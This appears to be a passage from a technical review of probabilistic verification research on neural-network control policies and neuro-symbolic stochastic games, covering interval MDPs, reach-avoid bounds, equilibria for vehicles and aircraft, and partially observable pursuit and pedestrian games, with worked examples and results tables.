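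Their policies choose at random among a few actions, with probabilities that depend on the state. Bacci and Parker's 2020 method handled policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and chance came from actions that might fail. In the 2022 paper, the policy's choice is the only source of chance, because the effect of each action is known exactly and there is no sensor noise.

The state consists of continuous quantities such as distance and speed, so it can take infinitely many values. The method groups states into regions, for example all states with a distance between 5 and 6 metres and a speed between 28 and 29 metres per second. For each region and action, it computes a region that contains every state the action can lead to. It also computes the highest and lowest scores the network can give each action within the region, using mixed-integer linear programming, a standard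 optimisation technique. This is possible because each unit in these networks either passes on its input or outputs zero, and a 0-or-1 variable can represent which of the two it does.

A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose that in one region the score for braking lies between 1 and 2, and the score for accelerating lies between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is then at least e/(e + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62 and at most e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88.

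The regions and probability ranges form an interval MDP. An extension of PRISM computes the highest probability of failure that the ranges allow. Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability cannot be higher.

The width of the ranges matters more as the number of steps grows. If the probability of failure in each step lies between 1% and 3%, the probability of at least one failure in ten steps lies between 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% and 1 − 0.97¹⁰ = 26.3%. These limits neither prove nor refute a requirement that the ten-step probability be at most 15%. If using smaller regions lowers the upper limit per step to 1.5%, the upper limit over ten steps falls to 14.0% and the requirement holds. In the full method only the upper limit is a guarantee, because the calculation also assumes the worst about where in each region the system is.

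The program therefore splits a region in two if the range for any action is wider than a set threshold. To decide where to cut, it samples 1,000 states and looks for the line that best separates those where the action is likely from those where it is unlikely. In the braking example, the range is 0.26 wide, so the program would keep the region whole with a threshold of 0.33 but split it with a threshold of 0.1.

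Bacci and Parker tested three control problems. The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 units each for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other two problems. A selection of the results, from a four-core desktop computer, shows how much the bound depends on the regions:

| Problem | Steps | Shape of regions | Upper limit on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0 | 1 |
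| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Octagons | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, coarse regions | 7 | Rectangles | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control, fine regions | 7 | Octagons | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.057 | 69 |

For the ball with a wide range of starting states, approximating the reachable states with rectangles gives an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure, although the true probability is zero. Octagons fit the reachable states more closely and prove that the policy is safe. A high bound may therefore result from a coarse approximation rather than a bad policy.

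The numbers of steps are small, and are typically the largest that the program could handle in three hours. In the cruise-control problem, a car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The following car starts 3 to 10 metres behind, at 26 to 32 metres per second, and can brake or accelerate by 1 metre per second squared. If every combination of starting distance and speed is allowed, some starts make a collision unavoidable. A car that is 3 metres behind and 4 metres per second too fast needs 8 metres to match speeds, so it collides after about 0.8 seconds even if it brakes all the time. The limit of 0.031 can hold only because the seven steps end before then.

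### Unlimited time and learned environments

*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021), also written without Kwiatkowska, had already given a guarantee with no time limit, though of a different kind. Its model contains no probabilities, because the policy always takes the action with the highest score and disturbances can take any value within fixed limits. The method either proves that failure is impossible or is inconclusive.

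The program computes a set that contains every state the system can reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If a new set lies entirely within the earlier ones, the system can never reach a state outside them. If none of these sets contains a bad state, the policy is safe forever. The search may never end, or a set may be so large that it includes a bad state the system can't reach.

The result again depends on the choice of shape. For a cruise-control policy with starting distances of 20 to 40 metres, rectangles were so coarse that they included a collision. Octagons represented the distance between the cars and excluded collisions, but they also included the cars' positions along the road, which keep increasing, so no set ever fell within the earlier ones. The researchers then designed a shape that represents the distance but not the positions, and used it to prove the policy safe.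 A person must find such a shape for each problem, and the method cannot certify a policy that fails very rarely.

Both methods assume that correct equations for the environment are available. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) instead used data to train a Bayesian neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Their method computes a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal within N steps while avoiding unsafe states. Kwiatkowska co-authored the paper, and CORDIS lists it among FUN2MODEL's results.

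The calculation runs backwards from the goal, as value iteration does. The program divides the states into small cells and gives the goal cells the value 1. For every other cell, it draws sets of weights and keeps those with which every state in the cell moves to a cell worth at least some value v. The new value of the cell is

v × ηⁿ × (probability of the weights it kept),

where n is the number of state variables and η is the share of the random noise in each variable that the calculation covers. In the experiments n is 4 and η is 0.99. If v is 0.95 and the weights have a probability of 0.9, the value is 0.95 × 0.99⁴ × 0.9 = 0.82. The noise factor alone costs about 4% per step, so a cell ten steps from the goal can never have a guaranteed probability above 0.67, however good the policy is.

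Wicker and colleagues also used the calculation to build policies by choosing in each cell the action with the highest guaranteed value. The test problem was a point moving around obstacles on a plane, and the main network had a single hidden layer of 50 units. On the hardest benchmark, the new policies had more than four times as many certifiable states as policies learned from data alone, and more than three times the average guaranteed probability. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of variables. With four variables, halving the width of the cells multiplies their number by 16. The researchers say the method does not yet scale to state-of-the-art reinforcement-learning problems.

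The guarantee applies to the learned model, which also draws new weights at every step. A real vehicle that pulls to the left does so constantly and may hit a wall. The model redraws the pull at each step, so pulls to the left and right tend to cancel out, and the calculated probability of success could be too high.

### Developments since 2024

The published experiments on learned control cover only small networks and problems with a few variables, and the traffic-light network is nearly ten years old. Their figures therefore don't describe the networks in today's vehicles. More recent papers address different questions as well as using different methods. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) checks one random policy for an environment that is already an MDP. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*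 (2025) criticises the usual verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" as too coarse, because some unsafe actions are only marginally so. For example, that verdict treats steering slightly too close to a kerb the same as steering into a wall.

Kwiatkowska's own work has moved from single verdicts to preimages, the sets of all inputs that lead a network to a given output. CORDIS lists among FUN2MODEL's 2025 results a paper by Yannik Schnitzer, Alessandro Abate and Parker on learning policies that are provably robust when the environment's parameters are uncertain. The paper addresses an assumption behind the earlier cruise-control results, which hold for one fixed set of equations.

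## Games between agents that see through neural networks

In the cruise-control problem, the car in front keeps a constant speed. Real drivers and pedestrians make their own decisions, and an MDP can include them only if the designer knows how likely each decision is. A stochastic game is an MDP in which two or more agents choose actions, and the next state is then drawn from a probability distribution. A program can look for a policy whose guarantee holds whatever the other agents do, so the designer does not need to know how likely their decisions are.

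### Worst cases and equilibria

In a zero-sum game, one agent tries to maximise a quantity and the other tries to minimise it. The value of the game is the most the first agent can guarantee, whatever policy the second uses.

Suppose a security robot can guard one of two exits, and an intruder picks an exit at the same moment. The robot catches the intruder every time if both choose the left exit, and half the time if both choose the right. A robot that always guards the same exit guarantees nothing, because the intruder can use the other one. If the robot guards the left exit with probability p, it catches an intruder who goes left with probability p and one who goes right with probability 0.5(1 − p). These are equal at p = 1/3, so the value of the game is 1/3. A one-step game like this is called a matrix game because a table of payoffs describes it completely. For longer games, value iteration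 solves a matrix game in each state instead of taking the maximum over one agent's actions.

Treating every other agent as an opponent can be too pessimistic. Suppose two drivers meet at a bridge with room for one car. Going first is worth 2 to a driver, going second is worth 1, waiting forever is worth 0, and a collision is worth −10 to each. A driver who assumes the worst should go with probability 1/13, which guarantees an average of only 2/13 (about 0.15). But the other driver doesn't want a collision either. If one goes and the other waits, they get 2 and 1, and neither can do better by changing only their own choice. A set of policies with this property is a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring it. For example, a traffic light that picks the first car at random would give each driver 1.5 on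 average.

A zero-sum guarantee holds even if the other agent behaves irrationally, but an equilibrium guarantees nothing if that agent deviates from its equilibrium strategy or if the designer has misjudged its objectives.

### An early driving game

The group applied stochastic games to driving before it added neural networks. In *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (2013), Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed policies for autonomous urban driving that had to meet several requirements at once. Each requirement was either an LTL formula or a target for an expected total reward. For each state, value iteration computes a Pareto front of the combinations of values that the car can guarantee, instead of a single number.

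A policy that never chooses at random may need unlimited memory to meet all the requirements. Chen and colleagues kept their policies compact by letting the memory change at random. For example, suppose one policy guarantees arrival with probability 1 and an expected reward of 4, while another guarantees arrival with probability 0.8 and an expected reward of 10. A car that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between them, and remembers the result, needs only one bit of memory to guarantee arrival with probability 0.9 and an expected reward of 7.

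Kwiatkowska's group built the method into PRISM-games. In *PRISM-games* (2017), Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche list autonomous transport, security protocols and energy management among the tool's applications. Version 3.0, from 2020, also handles equilibria and games in which the agents act at the same time. But the tool needs a finite set of states and cannot represent a neural network that classifies what an agent sees.

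### Cutting a continuous world into regions

*Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a game model in which agents perceive their environment through neural networks. The environment's state is a list of real numbers, such as the positions of two cars. Each agent has a finite set of local states and a neural network that classifies the environment's state. The network's output is called a percept. The designer writes explicit rules that determine which actions an agent can take and how its local state changes.

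In each step, the agents choose their actions at the same time. Their local states change, possibly at random, and the environment moves to a new state. The networks then produce new percepts.

A classifier has finitely many outputs, so it divides the infinitely many environment states into finitely many regions, each with a single percept. The networks in this work use the same on-or-off units as Bacci and Parker's policies, so their scores are linear functions of the input as long as no unit switches on or off. The boundaries between regions are therefore made of flat pieces, and each region is a polytope or a union of several. A program can store each polytope as a list of linear inequalities.

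If the rewards are also constant within each region, the program can store one value per region, though it sometimes has to cut the regions further. For example, in a corridor with cells one metre long, a robot that moves half a metre per step stays in the same cell if it starts in the first half, but reaches the next cell if it starts in the second. The two halves can have different values, so the program splits the cell. It needs no further cuts here, because each step now maps every half-cell exactly onto another.

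Each round of value iteration divides the state space as finely as needed, solves the matrix game at any one state in each piece, and assigns the resulting value to the whole piece. This is exact because all the states in a piece lead to the same game.

In the test problem, one vehicle tries to park and another tries to crash into it. They move in a square with sides of length 4, which the classifier divides into 16 cells. The first vehicle gains 1,000 for parking safely and loses 1,000 if it crashes on the way, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.6 per step. The program took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds (about 64 minutes). Each step covers half a cell, so the final division was an 8 × 8 grid for each vehicle, with 4,096 combinations of positions for each of the two parking spaces the first vehicle might be heading for.

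The researchers also computed the regions for a neural network with ten hidden units, but they solved the game with a simpler classifier whose boundaries are grid lines. Those lines match up after one round of cuts, but a network's irregular boundaries generally would not, so the number of pieces could grow much faster with a network.

Some of the resulting moves look odd. In one area, the first vehicle cannot avoid a crash and drives away to delay it, because the penalty for crashing one step later is only 600. The move is optimal for the stated rewards, but few designers would want a later crash to carry a smaller penalty.

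### Equilibria for parking and aircraft

Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, studied agents whose goals differ but are not directly opposed. Their program lists everything that can happen from a fixed starting state over a fixed number of steps, and runs the networks only on the states that occur. It does not need to compute regions, so it works with any kind of network.

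The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which works back from the last step, here choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff at each point. The result can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a late stage has one equilibrium that gives the two agents 0 and 8, and another that gives them 5 and 2. Backward induction picks 0 and 8 because the total is higher. The first agent therefore takes an early option that gives it 1 and the other agent −99. The total is −98, although the agents could have had 7 from the other equilibrium.

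Their algorithm, frozen subgame improvement, starts from an equilibrium found by backward induction. It repeatedly picks one possible course of events and improves the decisions along it, keeping all other decisions fixed. Every round produces an equilibrium with a total at least as high as before, although it may not be the highest possible.

In a parking example on a 5 × 4 grid, each move reduced a vehicle's reward by 1, and the second vehicle earned a bonus of 5.5 for visiting a particular cell. With six steps, backward induction for correlated equilibria produced a plan in which the second vehicle collected its bonus and the first went to the nearest space. The second vehicle then had no time to reach the remaining space, and the total reward was −2.5. The new algorithm found a plan with a higher total in which both vehicles parked. With eight steps, both methods found the same plan,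 with a total of −1.5. This example used exact positions and no neural network.

The aircraft study is based on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system in which nine neural networks issue advisories to climb or descend. Their inputs are the difference in altitude, the two climb rates and the time until the aircraft lose their horizontal separation. Each pilot has a level of trust in the system, from 1 to 4, which changes randomly in a way that depends on whether the pilot follows the advice. When the pilots followed equilibrium policies, the aircraft reached a safe difference in altitude sooner than a zero-sum analysis would suggest, because that analysis treats one pilot as trying to cause a collision.

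In a second version, the pilots also cared about fuel and trust. With two or three seconds left, they always followed the advisories. With four seconds left, they ignored 20% to 25% of them, and the altitude difference was 199, just short of the safety limit of 200. The computation grew quickly with the number of seconds left, so the analysis covers only the last moments of an encounter. In the version with the most uncertainty about trust, going from two seconds to four raised the number of states from 251 to 36,639 and the time to build the model from 0.1 seconds to 25 minutes.

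Both of these game models let a policy depend on the full state. The percepts affect which actions are available, but the agent can also use exact positions that its network does not output and a real car cannot access.

### When the car has only its network's output

In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), Yan, Santos and colleagues removed this advantage for one of the two agents. In their main example, a car approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road. The car knows its own speed and past actions, but learns about the pedestrian only through a network that classifies them as "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely" to cross. The pedestrian sees everything, including the car's percept and past actions. The game is zero-sum, so the modelled pedestrian tries to cause a collision.

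Assuming that the pedestrian sees the full state is deliberately conservative. A fully informed pedestrian can do anything a less informed one could, so a guarantee that holds against the fully informed pedestrian also holds against the less informed one. The assumption also makes the problem easier to solve, because the pedestrian can work out the car's belief exactly. If neither agent saw the full state, each would need a belief about the other's belief, and so on without end.

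The car's belief depends on the policy it expects from the pedestrian. Suppose the pedestrian is equally likely to be at A or B, and would step out with probability 1 from A but only 0.2 from B. If the car's network then gives a percept that is possible only if the pedestrian has stepped out, the probability that the pedestrian came from A rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83. The program stores a belief as a list of exact positions with weights, called particles. The team's earlier method for a single agent with neural perception could store beliefs as regions instead. Particles can approximate a belief of any shape, but a good approximation may need many particles and is more sensitive to disturbances than regions are.

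### Closing the gap between two bounds

The algorithm, one-sided NS-HSVI, computes lower and upper bounds on the value of the game and gradually narrows the gap between them. HSVI stands for heuristic search value iteration, an existing method for POMDPs.

The lower bound is based on a set of candidate functions, each of which gives, for every region, an amount that the car can guarantee from there. To evaluate the bound at a belief, the program averages each candidate's values using the belief's weights and takes the highest average. Suppose the belief is 0.7 for one region and 0.3 for another. A candidate with values (10, −5) gives 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, which is higher than the 4 from a candidate with values (4, 4). If the belief is 0.5 for each region, the first candidate gives only 2.5, so the second is better. They are equal when the first region has probability 0.6.

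The upper bound uses a list of beliefs for which the program has an upper limit on the value. Suppose the limit is 10 if the car is certain of the first region and 6 if it is certain of the second. At a belief of 0.7 and 0.3, the value cannot exceed 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8, because knowing the region could only help the car. With the lower bound of 5.5, the value at this belief lies between 5.5 and 8.8. If a belief is not a mixture of those on the list, the program adds a penalty that grows with the difference.

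To tighten the bounds at a belief, the program uses linear programming to solve two small matrix games, one with the lower bound and one with the upper. The payoffs are the immediate reward plus the discounted bound on future rewards. The opponent can choose a different action for each particle, since it knows which one is real. The program then adds a new candidate function and a new upper limit, and moves on to a possible next belief, favouring those that are likely to occur and still have a wide gap between their bounds. When it has gone far enough, it returns along the same path and updates the bounds again.

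Yan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two bounds at the starting belief eventually falls below any chosen tolerance. Both bounds are still valid if the program stops early. The proof assumes that the game has a value, which may not be true when there are infinitely many states.

### Pursuit and pedestrian experiments

In the pursuit game, a pursuer tries to catch an evader in a 3-by-3 square. The pursuer uses a network with one hidden layer of 14 units to identify which of nine cells it is in. This network's regions consist of 48 polytopes, and those of a second, less accurate network consist of 50. The pursuer earns 100 whenever the two are in the same cell, and the game continues after a capture.

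The results below are for a selection of the runs. "Starts" is the number of exact positions in the initial belief.

| Game | Starts | Discount | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 1 | 0.7 | 5.07 | 9.18 | 15 |
| One pursuer | 1 | 0.7 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 |
| One pursuer | 2 | 0.7 | 4.53 | 11.57 | 120 |
| One pursuer, less accurate network | 1 | 0.99 | 34.97 | 35.97 | 3 |
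| Two pursuers | 1 | 0.7 | 14.13 | 39.94 | 120 |
| Car and pedestrian | 1 | 0.7 | 620.54 | 666.67 | 120 |
| Car and pedestrian | 2 | 0.7 | 526.34 | 666.67 | 120 |

With a discount of 0.7, a value between 5.28 and 6.63 is roughly equivalent to a certain capture eight steps from now, which is worth 100 × 0.7⁸, or about 5.8. The program slows down as it runs because its linear programs grow with every candidate function and upper limit. It completed 169 rounds in the first 15 minutes, but only 95 more in the next 105 minutes. The initial beliefs are also very simple. With one possible start, the pursuer initially knows exactly where the evader is, and becomes uncertain only because it cannot see the evader's moves. Adding a second possible start left a gap of 7.04 between the bounds after two hours, compared with 1.35 for one start.

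In simulations, the less accurate network placed the pursuer in cell G when it was in E, and one step later in A when it was in B. The pursuer's available moves depend on the cell where the network places it, and in A it may not go left or down because this would take it out of the square. It therefore explored less of the square, and the evader hid in cells that the pursuer never visited. The run with this network finished early because the pursuer could reach fewer regions. Its value is not comparable with those of the other runs, because a discount of 0.99 gives later captures much more weight.

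For the car, the researchers trained a network on PIE, a public dataset of recorded pedestrians. The network receives the pedestrian's last two positions relative to the car. The car can travel at up to 30 km/h and can brake, accelerate or keep its speed. In one simulated crossing, the network recognised the pedestrian's intention early and the car avoided a collision. From another starting point, the network recognised the intention much later, and the researchers could not find a policy that was always safe.

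The bounds for this game do not establish whether the car can avoid a crash. The text describes a penalty of 200 for a crash, but the reported values fit an equivalent scale that awards 200 for every step without one. On that scale, never crashing is worth 200/(1 − 0.7) = 666.67. The upper bound stayed at this figure throughout, so it does not rule out a perfectly safe policy. The best lower bound is 46 below this figure, while a single step in the crash zone five steps from the start would reduce the value by only 200 × 0.7⁵, or about 34, so the lower bound does not prove that the car avoids a crash. A discounted reward is a poor substitute for a collision probability if the designer cares equally about early and late crashes.

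A complete policy for such a game can also take a lot of memory. *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024), by the same team, uses continual resolving, which works out what to do in each situation as it arises instead of storing an answer for every situation in advance.

### Regions, preimages and larger networks

To find the regions, a program computes the preimage of each percept, which limits how large the network can be. With two inputs, each unit in a single hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line, so 14 units divide the plane into at most 106 pieces. With 100 units, the maximum is 5,051 pieces for two inputs and about 4.1 million for four. The boundaries between percepts can cut these pieces further, and the game solver adds more cuts in every round.

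The networks in these games take coordinates as input, whereas the traffic-light network in the previous section took whole images. In the model, a given position always produces the same percept. Rain or low sun can change a real camera-based network's output for a pedestrian standing in the same place, but the model omits such errors unless the designer adds the weather to the environment's state and trains the network on it.

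The partially observable game solver computed exact preimages using a 2020 method by Matoba and Fleuret. Kwiatkowska's group has since developed PREMAP, a tool that approximates preimages, and a faster successor appeared in 2025. Using approximate preimages in the game solver would require changes to the solver itself. Near a boundary, an approximation can leave a strip of states whose percept is uncertain, and the solver would have to allow for every possible percept there to keep its bounds valid.

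The designer must also supply exact rules for how the environment responds to each pair of actions. The theory of partial observation covers only two agents, while a busy junction has many, most with only a partial view. Yan and colleagues suggest merging neighbouring polytopes to save time. They also propose to study games in which both agents have partial information but their observations are public, which would avoid some of the difficulty of beliefs about beliefs.
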